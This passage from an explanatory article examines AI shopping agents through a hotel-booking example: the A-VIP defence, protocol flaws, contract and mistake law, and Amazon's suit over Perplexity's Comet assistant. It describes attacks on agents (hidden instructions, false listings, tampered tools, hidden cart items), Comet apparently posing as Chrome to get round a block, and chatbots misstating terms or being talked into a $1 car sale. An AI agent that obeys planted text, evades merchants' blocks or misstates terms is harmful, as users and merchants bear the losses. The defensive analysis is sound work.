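Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which adds checks at three points:

- **Looking up payment methods.** The agent can no longer name an account. It requests a single-use token for the logged-in user, which works only for one cart and one merchant.
- **Assembling the cart.** The software records the products and prices that the agent displayed and compares them with the signed cart. It rejects hidden items, changed prices, excess quantities, totals that don't add up and payments to a different merchant.
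- **Choosing a product.** If the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request, and the user stated no budget, the user has to confirm.

The first two checks stopped the attacks they were built for and rejected no legitimate purchases in the tests. The cart check accepted all 68 carts that resulted from false claims, since each contained a real product at its listed price, but the confirmation rule flagged them all.

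The whole defence needs about 20 milliseconds of processor time per transaction and no extra calls to a language model. Its main drawback is interruptions. In 24 legitimate requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, the rule required confirmation for all 16 without a stated budget and for none of the 8 with one. The researchers also tried scanning merchants' text for suspicious wording, but this worked less well. The scanner flagged 12 percent of harmless text in a stress test, and reworded versions of the cart attack evaded it 79 percent of the time.

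The hotel booking exposes a weakness in the confirmation rule, which treats a stated budget as approval for any price within it. A traveller who set a $600 limit would not be asked to confirm the $590 room. Louck and colleagues write that stating a budget avoids interruptions without reducing protection, but this holds only if the budget is too low for the more expensive product. Elsewhere they say that purchases within a generous budget would still go to the confirmation rule, which contradicts their description of the rule. To protect this traveller, the rule would have to compare $590 with $510 whatever the limit, which would cause more interruptions. It would still miss a bad room that the hotel offered at the lowest price, as the researchers acknowledge.

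A-VIP also assumes that the shopping agent honestly records what it displayed, whereas AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code outside the model's control could keep that record instead. Even then, the defence would only compare the agent's choice with the displayed options, without examining why the agent made that choice.

### What version 0.2 fixed

Version 0.2 deals best with the flaws that code can detect. A payment mandate must refer to its checkout, so a thief cannot use the traveller's mandate for a different booking. Replay protection is less complete, because payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to.

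| Failure | Status in version 0.2 | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a payment mandate for another checkout | Fixed, if verifiers follow the rules | None needed |
| Someone uses one mandate twice | Partly fixed | Verifiers record every use |
| An agent falls back to version 0.1 | Open | Agents refuse anything but the expected version |
| A wallet relies on unsigned risk data | Open | Verifiers require an authorised source's signature |
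| An agent looks up another customer's payment methods | Open in the sample code | The wallet accepts only the logged-in user's session |
| A misleading listing changes the agent's choice | Open, within the signed limits | Models verify claims, and users confirm more expensive choices |

Constraints cannot prevent the lookup of another customer's payment methods, because the lookup happens before any mandate exists. Louck and colleagues reported this flaw to the protocol's vendor, which accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to fix it.

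### Would another protocol do better?

Switching protocols would not protect the traveller from the false listing. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 142 papers, specifications and reports and compared seven protocols for commerce between agents, including AP2 and x402. None covers all five areas they examined: whether the agent itself is compromised, who authorises a transaction, how agents come to trust each other, market manipulation and regulation. The researchers list the integrity of the agent as outside the scope of AP2, x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo.

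The paper also describes twelve ways in which a failure in one part of the system causes harm in another, and calls four of them the most immediate. In these four, an agent may read hidden instructions, receive false data from a tool, use a tool that alters the payment after the agent has decided, or run software that someone has tampered with. The paper calls two of the other eight speculative. Its assessment of AP2 itself is less reliable than the overall pattern it describes, because it presents AP2 as a way for agents to negotiate payments, and negotiation is outside AP2's scope.

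In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) compare six reasons one agent might trust another and conclude that none is sufficient alone. Applying these reasons to the false listing shows why.

| Reason for trust | In the hotel booking | Why the false listing could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Credential from a third party | A trade body certifies the hotel | A certified hotel can still lie about a room |
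| The other side's own claims | The hotel's listing | The listing is the lie |
| Cryptographic proof | The signed checkout | It proves the terms, not that the $510 room is gone |
| Money at stake | A deposit that the hotel forfeits for cheating | Someone has to detect the lie |
| Reputation | Reviews by earlier guests | A new or renamed hotel has no record |
| Constraints | The $600 limit | $590 is within it |

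Hu and Rong recommend requiring proof and money at stake before any high-impact action, with credentials and reputation as additional signals. They compared designs and ran no experiments. The deposit needed for a hotel room could be large. If a false listing earns the hotel an extra $80 and travellers detect only one in ten, the hotel must lose at least $800 each time it is caught for lying to bring no profit on average.

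## When is a deal between two automated systems a contract?

Suppose nobody misleads either agent. They agree on the refundable room at $510, the hotel signs the checkout, and the traveller's mandates pass every check. A week later another guest offers $700 for the same nights, and the hotel tells the traveller that it never agreed to anything because no employee saw the booking. The traveller can claim damages for breach only if the agents' exchange created a contract.

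Courts in common-law countries look for an offer, an acceptance, an exchange of value and an intention to be legally bound. The first three are easy to find in the booking. The hotel's agent offered the room at $510, the traveller's agent accepted, and each side promised something the other wanted. Intention is harder to find, because no person meant to trade these two nights for $510. The traveller set limits on Monday and was asleep when the agents settled the price on Wednesday. The hotel's staff had only told their agent not to go below $420.

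The puzzle is easier to resolve because courts judge intention by outward conduct, not private thoughts. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Virginia's highest court enforced the sale of a farm that the owner had written out on a restaurant bill, although he insisted he had been joking. In the hotel booking, the relevant conduct came before the bargaining, when the traveller signed a mandate that let software buy a room and the hotel connected its own software to its booking system. A reasonable outsider would conclude from these acts that both were willing to be bound by the deal their software reached.

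Judges have reasoned this way about simpler machines. In the English case *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning treated a car park's automatic ticket machine as a standing offer from its owner. But the owner had chosen the price and terms in advance. If a hotel's AI agent offers late checkout to a guest who gives up the right to a refund, nobody at the hotel chose those terms, so it is harder to say that the hotel intended them. US legislators dealt with this objection a quarter of a century ago.

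### Section 14 and the E-SIGN Act

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act deals with automated deals in its Section 14. The version in force in Massachusetts, the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, contains three rules:

1. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms.
2. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one, for example when the individual does something that they know will complete the deal.
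3. The ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms.

The hotel's excuse fails under rule 1, which covers the booking that the traveller's agent made alone on Wednesday, even though no employee took part. If the traveller had approved the final checkout with a fingerprint, rule 2 would apply instead, because a person would have dealt with the hotel's software. According to the act's official comments, the parties supply the intention a contract requires by programming and using the machine.

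Under rule 1 a contract "may" arise, so a court still has to find an offer and an acceptance in the messages. "We could probably do $510" is not an offer. If the hotel's agent offers $510 and the traveller's agent replies "yes, with late checkout", the traditional common-law rule treats the reply as a counter-offer, and the hotel is not bound.

The moment of agreement can also be unclear. The agents might settle on $510 in conversation at 2:00 and the hotel sign the checkout at 2:05. If the hotel's agent announces at the start that only a signed checkout binds the hotel, nothing it says at 2:00 commits anyone. Without that announcement, a court could find that the conversation made the contract. The hotel has good reason to make the announcement, particularly if its agent might be talked into offering the room at $300.

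Rule 3 leaves ordinary contract law to decide whether the hotel owes the free breakfast that its agent promised but the signed checkout omitted. Under the American parol evidence rule, a document that both sides meant as the complete and final statement of their deal overrides earlier promises. If a court read the checkout that way, it would probably exclude the breakfast. If the checkout merely recorded the room, dates and price, the court could add the breakfast, provided the traveller could prove the promise.

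The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN) has a similar rule at 15 U.S.C. 7001(h). A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, so long as each agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress allowed states to replace this part of E-SIGN by enacting the uniform act in its official form. The federal rule therefore matters most in New York, the only state that has not adopted the uniform act.

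E-SIGN does not define "legally attributable", but Section 9 of the uniform act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The other side can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. According to the official comments, a company's acts include purchase orders that its computer issues automatically.

For the hotel, attributing the booking to the traveller is mostly a matter of evidence. If a thief used the traveller's card number, the booking was not the traveller's act, so the traveller has no contract with the hotel, however carefully the hotel's agent negotiated. If the traveller falsely denies having sent the agent, the hotel can produce the open mandate and the credential behind the signature.

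Both statutes predate language models by two decades. The Uniform Law Commission, which wrote the uniform act, announced two drafting committees and five study committees in early 2026, none of them on AI agents (*New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)*, 2026). Their subjects included forged property deeds, the ownership of pets after divorce and subscription fees for car features. The closest to AI agents was a joint project with the American Law Institute on who bears the loss from fraudulent cheques and wire transfers.

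### The UNCITRAL Model Law

A traveller and a hotel in different countries may have no statute in common. UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 as a text for national legislatures to copy, and published it with a guide for legislators and judges (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review each action, even if the same input can produce different outputs, so it covers agents built on language models. The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they did not want to imply that software has a will of its own.

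Article 5 corresponds to rule 1 of Section 14. A court may not deny validity to a contract "on the sole ground" that no person reviewed or intervened in the actions that formed it. The same protection covers single steps, such as an offer or a notice of cancellation. The contract can still be challenged on any other ground. For example, if the hotel belongs to a chain whose contract with a corporate client requires a manager to approve each group booking, an automated group booking made without that approval can still fail. The drafters also included an optional paragraph on contracts that software performs. Some of them thought it useful for programs that carry out payments automatically, while others feared it would suggest that such contracts had previously been invalid.

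Under Article 6, a contract can be valid even if its terms exist only as computer code or depend on data that keeps changing. The hotel and the traveller could agree on a price in euros that follows the exchange rate until check-in, or write the refund rule as a program. But UNCITRAL cautions that code often only carries out a contract whose terms are written elsewhere. If the booking conditions promise a full refund up to 24 hours before arrival and the program cuts off refunds at 48 hours, national rules on evidence and interpretation determine which prevails, because Article 6 does not cover such conflicts.

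Between parties to a contract, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure they have agreed on. If there is no agreed procedure, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Strangers like the traveller and the hotel will seldom have negotiated a procedure, but both may have accepted a booking platform's rules. Those rules might attribute to the traveller every booking that carries a closed mandate linked to the traveller's signed open mandate.

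It isn't always obvious who that person is. The traveller chose the agent and set the limits, but a technology company built it, runs it on its own servers and can change the model overnight. UNCITRAL wants courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action. It lists factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its operating limits, who benefited, the purpose of the contract and the usual practice in the trade. In the hotel booking, most of these point to the traveller, who set the $600 maximum and will stay in the room. Operating the agent does not make the company the buyer. The traveller may still have a claim against the company for a faulty product, which the Model Law does not address.

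An agent's action is still attributed to its principal when the result is surprising. If the traveller's agent accepts $595, the traveller cannot avoid attribution by showing that nobody expected it to pay so much. An optional Article 8 limits the other side's right to rely on some unexpected actions, but that rule concerns who bears the loss rather than attribution.

The Model Law leaves much to national law, including mistake, liability, consumer protection and all of agency law. Its drafters also considered a rule for establishing what a party intended or knew when only its software was involved. One suggestion was to look at how the party had designed the system and the circumstances in which the party deployed it. The commission dropped the idea because national requirements vary so much, and left the question to judges. A legislature that adopts the Model Law therefore removes the objection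 that no human took part, but does not fully settle how to establish intention.

A model law has no force until a state enacts it, so Articles 5 to 7 apply to the booking only if an enacting state's law governs the contract. UNCITRAL (2026) lists which states have enacted each of its model laws. Uptake can be wide, though slow. More than 90 states had enacted its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce by the time it adopted the new one. The Commonwealth has drafted a law that combines UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one, to make adoption easier for its members, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

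### England without a special statute

England has no equivalent of Section 14 and relies on general contract law. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in *Smart legal contracts: Advice to Government* (2021) that existing law could accommodate automated contracts without new legislation. Parties can reach agreement through programs they have chosen to deploy, and courts apply the usual objective test to decide whether they meant to be bound.

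An English court would probably reach the same result for the hotel booking as an American one, though less directly. English courts presume that people who make commercial deals intend legal consequences, so the hotel would have to show why a reasonable traveller should have thought otherwise. A signed checkout and an accepted payment make that difficult. But the English approach relies on cases about simpler machines, so a hotel with enough at stake can still argue that a language model is different. In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission raised legal personality for AI systems as one possible response to gaps in liability but did not recommend it.

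### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

All of these rules treat the software as a tool. A human travel agent, by contrast, is a separate legal person from the traveller, and agency law has detailed rules on what the agent may do, what they owe the traveller and what the hotel may assume. Lawyers disagree about how many of those rules should apply to software.

In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), Deborah DeMott, sole reporter for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, says she thinks agentic AI is clearly an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, not the common-law agent of either. Mik agrees in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026). An agent must be able to consent, owe loyalty, and pay for losses it causes. Software cannot consent or owe loyalty, and more computing power won't give it the legal capacity or assets it would need to pay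 for losses. DeMott also warns against borrowing parts of agency law selectively, because the terms lose their meaning without the detailed rules behind them.

Mark Riedl and Deven Desai view borrowing from agency law more favourably in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025). They compare how computer scientists and lawyers handle incomplete instructions. A human agent has implied authority to do what the principal would reasonably want, and developers face much the same problem when they try to make a model act on such instructions. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have neglected two other concerns of agency law, loyalty to the principal and fair treatment of the third parties an agent deals with. They use agency law as a guide to building and governing these systems, which does not require a court to accept that the software is anyone's legal agent. Their position is therefore compatible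 with DeMott's on most points, but it conflicts with that of anyone who would apply agency rules directly to decide a case.

The table shows what would change in the hotel booking.

| Issue | If the software counted as a legal agent | If the software is a tool |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts a rate the traveller had ruled out | The rate binds the traveller only if the agent had actual or apparent authority | The acceptance is the traveller's own act, unless contract law offers a way out |
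| The traveller decides to keep an unauthorised booking | The traveller can ratify it | Either the booking was binding already, or the parties need a new agreement |
| The agent favours hotels that pay commission | The agent breaches its duty of loyalty | Any duty belongs to the company that supplies the agent |
| The agent reads that the pool is closed | The law may treat the traveller as knowing it | The hotel needs another way to show that the traveller knew |

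Apparent authority makes the most difference when the hotel can see the limit. Suppose the open mandate sent to the hotel plainly requires a refundable rate, but the hotel's software sells the traveller's agent a non-refundable room for $430 anyway. Under agency law the traveller would probably not be bound, because someone who can see the limit cannot reasonably believe that the agent may exceed it. If the law instead treats the agent as a tool, the acceptance still counts as the traveller's act, and the traveller has to find protection elsewhere, for example in the law of mistake.

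DeMott accepts that apparent authority could be useful here even though software is not an agent, because a tool that a business presents to outsiders as able to act for it creates the same reasonable expectations as an agent would. Mik doubts this because the doctrine depends on the outsider seeing two parties, a principal and a representative, whereas a customer on a shopping website sees only the shop. She points to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal treated an airline's chatbot as part of its website. She also thinks the doctrine is unnecessary if the user of a tool is liable for it anyway, and even harder to apply between two AI agents.

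Signed mandates resolve part of her objection. An open mandate carries the traveller's signature and identifies the agent's key separately, so the hotel's systems receive evidence of two distinct roles. But the doctrine also depends on what the outsider reasonably believed, and perhaps nobody at the hotel believed anything about this booking. If so, a judge would have to ask what the hotel was entitled to assume when it set up its software to accept such mandates.

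Ratification means approving an unauthorised act after the event. Suppose the agent books a room for $640, above the signed limit, and the hotel fails to check. The traveller wants to keep the room. Under the restatement, a principal who knows the important facts can ratify by saying so or by acting accordingly, such as by checking in. The contract then counts as valid from the start. The traveller must accept the whole deal, including its cancellation terms, and the hotel can withdraw before the traveller ratifies. Ratification is not available if the software is only a tool. If the law attributes the booking to the traveller, there is nothing to ratify. Otherwise, the traveller's arrival at the desk is at most a new offer, which the hotel can refuse if the price has gone up.

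The duty of loyalty matters most to the traveller. A human travel agent who secretly took commission from the hotel would breach that duty and could have to hand over the money. An AI agent that steers the traveller to a $595 room because of a secret commission breaches no duty of its own. The company behind it might be in breach if its terms of service promise to act in the user's interest, or if a court finds that the company, which can be a legal agent, agreed to act as the traveller's. But companies usually write their own terms, so consumers may seldom be able to hold them to such a duty unless legislators extend it.

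Agency law would not always favour the person using the software. It generally treats principals as knowing whatever their agents know that is relevant to the agents' duties. DeMott suggests that applying this rule to AI could simplify litigation, since outsiders struggle to prove what a company knew. Mik urges caution, because courts developed the rule for human memory and nobody can easily extract what a neural network has stored. The rule would be easier to apply to documents that an agent demonstrably opened. But if a traveller's agent skimmed forty hotel pages in a minute, the law could presume that the traveller knew of every notice on them.

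### May a merchant refuse to deal with agents?

These contract rules do not force the hotel to deal with software. The uniform act applies only between parties that have agreed to do business electronically, and the Model Law does not require anyone to use an automated system (Article 4). Subject to competition and discrimination law, a business can generally choose its customers and how it sells to them. The dispute is about what a business that refuses to deal with agents can do when one contacts it anyway.

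In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Amazon's conditions of use require AI agents to identify themselves. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet had presented itself as Google Chrome, and that within 24 hours of Amazon blocking it, Perplexity released a version that got around the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed how the assistant identified itself.

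On 9 March 2026, a district court found that Perplexity had likely broken both laws because Amazon had not authorised the access, even though its customers had (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

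On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). It held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity "accessed" Amazon's computers within the meaning of the federal act, because on the facts before the court the user accessed them with the assistant's help. The California claim was likely to fail for the same reason. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

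The judges relied on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon. The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The court read "whoever" to mean a person, so the assistant could not be the one gaining access. Because the act is mainly a criminal statute, the court also resolved any ambiguity against liability. It worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

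The ruling concerns access to computers, and the court did not consider whether an order placed through Comet binds the customer. It called the assistant a tool only "for statutory purposes". Its conclusion is consistent with DeMott's view but would not bind a judge deciding whether the $510 booking is a contract. The Ninth Circuit expressly declined to create a general legal regime for AI agents. It also left open tort claims and cases in which a company exercises more control over its agent. Because the appeal was about a preliminary injunction, the court assessed Amazon's chances of winning and did not finally decide the case.

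The reasoning may not apply to agents that bargain with other agents. If the traveller's agent runs on its provider's servers, it can contact the hotel's systems directly, without going through a browser on the traveller's machine. Cooley advises developers that such designs carry more risk. A hotel that puts its own agent online to negotiate with visitors would struggle to argue that the contact was unauthorised, but a hotel that had told the provider to stay away would have a stronger claim than Amazon did.

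Merchants can also use contract law. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) cites LinkedIn, which failed on appeal to stop the data company hiQ under the hacking statute. LinkedIn later established that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

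This shifts some of the risk to customers, since they are the ones who accept a shop's terms. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the blog's host, Eric Goldman, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He worries that people could accidentally incur serious liability if they have to check every site's terms before visiting, but he also thinks a site owner's clearly stated wish to exclude agents deserves some legal weight.

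Suppose the hotel's terms ban AI agents and the traveller's agent books the $510 room through a browser without identifying itself. The traveller may have broken the terms, if the site displayed them clearly enough and the traveller or the agent accepted them. A breach wouldn't automatically undo the booking. If the terms let the hotel cancel any reservation made by an agent, it can probably cancel this one and refund the money. If they only prohibit agents, the hotel has a complaint about how the traveller reached the checkout, but it also has a signed checkout and the $510, and a court could well require it to honour the booking.

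## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a bad deal?

Even when the law treats an agent's acceptance as the traveller's own act, it may still let the traveller out of the deal, depending on what went wrong. The table shows each side's gain or loss in four bookings, compared with having no deal.

| Booking | What went wrong | Traveller | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $640 room | The traveller signed a $600 cap, but the wallet's check failed | −$40 | +$220 |
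| The non-refundable room, $560 | The traveller said "refundable only" in a chat with the agent, but the signed mandate doesn't mention refunds | −$560 if the trip falls through | +$560 if it then resells the room for $420 |
| The noisy room, $510 | Nothing broke a limit, but the room is worth only $400 to this traveller | −$110 | +$90 |
| The $5 room | The hotel's agent offered the stay for $5 by error | +$595 | −$415 |

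In the $640 and $5 bookings, only the price is wrong. The room is still worth $180 more to the traveller than to the hotel. Cancelling would waste that surplus, so the two sides would do better to agree on a new price. The noisy room is worth less to the traveller than to the hotel, so the two together would be $20 better off without that booking.

### Quoine and unilateral mistake

A person who makes a mistake in a contract is usually still bound by it. An exception called unilateral mistake applies when the other side knew of the mistake and took the deal anyway. This exception is hard to apply to a deal between two agents, because neither principal knew anything about the deal when the agents made it.

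*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020, concerned automated trades made at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main source of buy and sell orders. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its quoting program, which could then no longer read prices elsewhere. This left few orders on the exchange. The exchange's software calculated from those orders that two customers trading with borrowed money could not cover their loans, so it automatically bought the currency ether for them with bitcoin at the best price available. The best remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program had too few orders to work from and fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.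 Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Four of the five judges found for B2C2 on that claim. They thought the customers' only mistake was to assume that the exchange would not break down. They did not consider this a mistake about a term of the contract, because both programs had worked as designed and had produced the price.

The majority also explained why Quoine would have lost even if that mistake counted. B2C2's program was deterministic, so the judges looked at what its programmer knew from when he wrote it until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. They answered no, because he had set the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened.

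Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought it artificial to ask what a programmer had foreseen. He would instead have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. B2C2's programmer had emailed Quoine the next morning under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have allowed the trades to be reversed because that would have harmed no third party.

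Neither approach helps the traveller with the $640 room, because a hotel would have no reason to suspect an error at that price. They don't help with the noisy room either, because the judges relied on *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case in which a racehorse trainer who wanted old oats bought new ones. Under that case, a seller may stay silent while a buyer misjudges the goods, provided the buyer is not mistaken about what the contract promises. The traveller has a stronger case over the non-refundable room, because the right to a refund is a term of the contract. But the traveller asked for a refundable room in a private chat, so the hotel could not have known of the mistake.

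The two approaches can give different answers for the $5 room. Any reasonable traveller would recognise $5 as an error, so Mance would probably let the hotel cancel. Under the majority's approach, the source of the error may matter. If an employee typed $5 instead of $500 into a price list, the hotel made a mistake about the price, which is a term. But if the employee correctly entered the $420 floor and the model offered $5, the hotel's only mistake was to assume that its agent would keep to that floor. That resembles the assumption that Quoine's exchange would not break down, for which the majority granted no relief.

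### Whose knowledge counts when nobody wrote the offer?

The majority in *Quoine* reasoned about deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for software that might have "a mind of its own". Nobody wrote the hotel agent's $5 offer or programmed the traveller's agent to accept it. The traveller typed a request, and the provider trained a model to handle millions of different requests.

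A court could still adapt the majority's test. The Singapore Court of Appeal required knowledge only of the type of mistake, not the precise error, and it counted anything the programmer learned before the contract. If a provider saw from its logs that its shopping agent regularly booked mispriced rooms, and left it running for that reason, the provider would meet the test but an ordinary traveller would not. *Quoine* gives no guidance on whether the provider's knowledge should count against the traveller, because B2C2's programmer was one of its own directors.

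Mance's test avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on who wrote the offer, but it provides less certainty. A $5 room is obviously an error, but a $250 room might be a last-minute sale, and a hotel that regretted a cheap booking could claim that its agent had malfunctioned. Mance also relied on equity, a flexible body of rules about fairness, and English courts may not accept that equity covers unilateral mistake.

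### Errors under the US statute

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act deals with errors in electronic records. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* (2002) contains its three main rules:

1. If both sides agreed to use a security procedure and only one did, the side that used it can escape the effect of an error that the procedure would have revealed to the other.
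2. An individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can escape its effect if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must give prompt notice, return anything received and not have benefited from it.
3. In all other cases, the parties' contract and ordinary law, including the law of mistake, apply.

The Future of Privacy Forum reads the second rule as letting people out of purchases made by their own shopping agents. But the official comment to the act limits the rule to human errors. It calls an electronic agent's error a "system error", which falls under the other two rules. A traveller who personally types the wrong dates into the hotel's chat can therefore cancel if no confirmation screen appeared. The second rule does not cover any of the four bookings, because software made the choice in each.

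The first rule could be more useful. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a verifiable chain of authority as the digital equivalent of an agreed security procedure. If the hotel had agreed to check mandates, the traveller's mandate permitted only refundable rooms, and the hotel's software skipped the check, the traveller would have a good argument for cancelling the $560 booking. The rule fits the $640 room badly because the check that failed was the wallet's, and the wallet is not a party to the booking.

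In either case, the section would first require the traveller to show that the error occurred "in a transmission between parties". The comment's examples are a computer that changes an order for 100 widgets to 1,000 and a buyer who types 1,000 by accident. An agent that chooses the wrong room and reports its choice accurately is a less obvious fit.

### A chatbot's false statement

Someone misled by an agent may be able to claim compensation without undoing the contract. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's terms did not allow retrospective refunds. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, Air Canada argued that it was not liable because the chatbot was legally separate from the airline and responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected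 this argument and awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement.

The tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can form a contract, because the customer already had a ticket. Its reasoning would help the traveller with the non-refundable room only if the hotel's agent had wrongly described that rate as refundable. It does not help a traveller who insists on the $5 room, because that claim depends on a contract at $5. When both sides use agents, the traveller might also struggle to prove reliance, which a claim over a false statement normally requires, because only software read the statement.

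### Article 8 of the UN Model Law

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting includes a rule for unexpected actions by software. Under Article 8, one party may not rely on what the other's system did if two conditions hold:

- The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

By default, whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of what it does. UNCITRAL made the Model Law's article on unexpected actions optional because the drafters felt that existing law could handle them and that a new rule might interfere with national law on mistake. A country can therefore enact the Model Law without the article, and parties can contract out of it.

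A traveller who signed a $600 cap can fairly argue that a $640 booking was unexpected. But the hotel normally cannot see the cap, so the second condition fails. It also fails for the non-refundable room, because the instruction stayed in the chat, where the hotel could not see it. The noisy room fails the first condition, since anyone who uses a shopping agent should expect an occasional disappointment.

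The $5 room probably meets both conditions. The hotel gave its agent a $420 floor, and the traveller should know that no hotel means to sell two nights for $5. The article would also defeat any claim by the user who, as Gilbert + Tobin recount, talked a General Motors dealer's chatbot into selling him a new car for $1. Like Mance's test, the article doesn't require that a programmer intended to exploit the error.

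The firm objects that reasonableness is an uncertain standard when "the unexpected is to be expected of AI". Researchers have measured how often shopping agents go over budget, and a hotel could cite their results to argue that the traveller should have expected a $640 booking. Users have a weaker claim to be surprised if their agent has a poor record. UNCITRAL's guide also describes unexpected outcomes as ones that the party would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, and a $40 overrun may not be serious enough to fit that description.

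### The European rules for consumers

The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, published in May 2025, would protect the traveller more, but they are model legislation for European lawmakers and not yet law. Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer if the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations, according to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). That summary mentions no requirement that the trader knew or should have known of the deviation.

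On that reading, the traveller could probably escape both the $640 room and the non-refundable one, and the hotel would lose two sales it had no reason to doubt. At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a professor at Wuhan University, raised concerns about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some provisions might go too far and undermine innovation. The institute also tries to prevent such losses through Article 6, which requires suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to what the assistant does, or opt out entirely.

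The next table assumes that the hotel cannot see the traveller's limits and that a model, not an employee, produced the $5 offer.

| Rule | $640 room | Non-refundable room | Noisy room | $5 room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quoine*, majority | Binding | Binding | Binding | Probably binding |
| *Quoine*, dissent | Binding | Binding | Binding | Hotel can cancel |
| US act, Section 10 | Left to mistake law | Left to mistake law | Left to mistake law | Left to mistake law |
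| Model Law, Article 8 | Binding | Binding | Binding | Hotel can cancel |
| European consumer rules, Article 22 | Probably not binding | Probably not binding | Binding | Left to other law |

If the mandate sent to the hotel plainly requires a refundable rate, the hotel should know that booking the non-refundable room was a mistake. This satisfies the second condition of Article 8 and strengthens the traveller's case under Mance's test. Under the majority's test, the traveller would still have to show that the people behind the hotel's software knew it would exploit such mistakes.

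### Draft terms for businesses

Companies can allocate these losses by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains clauses for companies whose agents deal with each other regularly or meet on a platform. Version 7, dated 28 May 2026, is a working draft that the European Law Institute's governing bodies had not approved. It is part of a joint project with UNCITRAL that is also meant to produce terms for consumers.

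The draft lets companies choose among three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". Suppose the traveller's employer has a framework contract with a hotel chain that lets agents book any room, refundable or not, for between $100 and $700 a stay. The employer sets its agent to book only refundable rooms for at most $600.

| An outcome is unexpected if it | $640 room | Non-refundable room | Noisy room | $5 room |
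|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | No | No | No | Yes |
| was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes |
| deviates from the parameters or objectives the user set | Yes | Yes | Only if the employer asked for quiet | Yes |

The third definition puts the most risk on the other side, which may not know the user's settings. It covers only settings made "in accordance with this contract", so the hotel chain could argue that a private $600 cap doesn't count when the contract allows $700.

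The companies then choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. In one version, the employer is automatically free of the deal. In another, the employer can object promptly, but it is released only if both companies agree, and a hotel that would lose $220 has little reason to agree. The other two versions require the employer to give prompt notice if it wants to reject the deal. Without a deadline, the employer could wait to see how prices moved and reject the $640 room only if they fell.

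### What providers' terms do now

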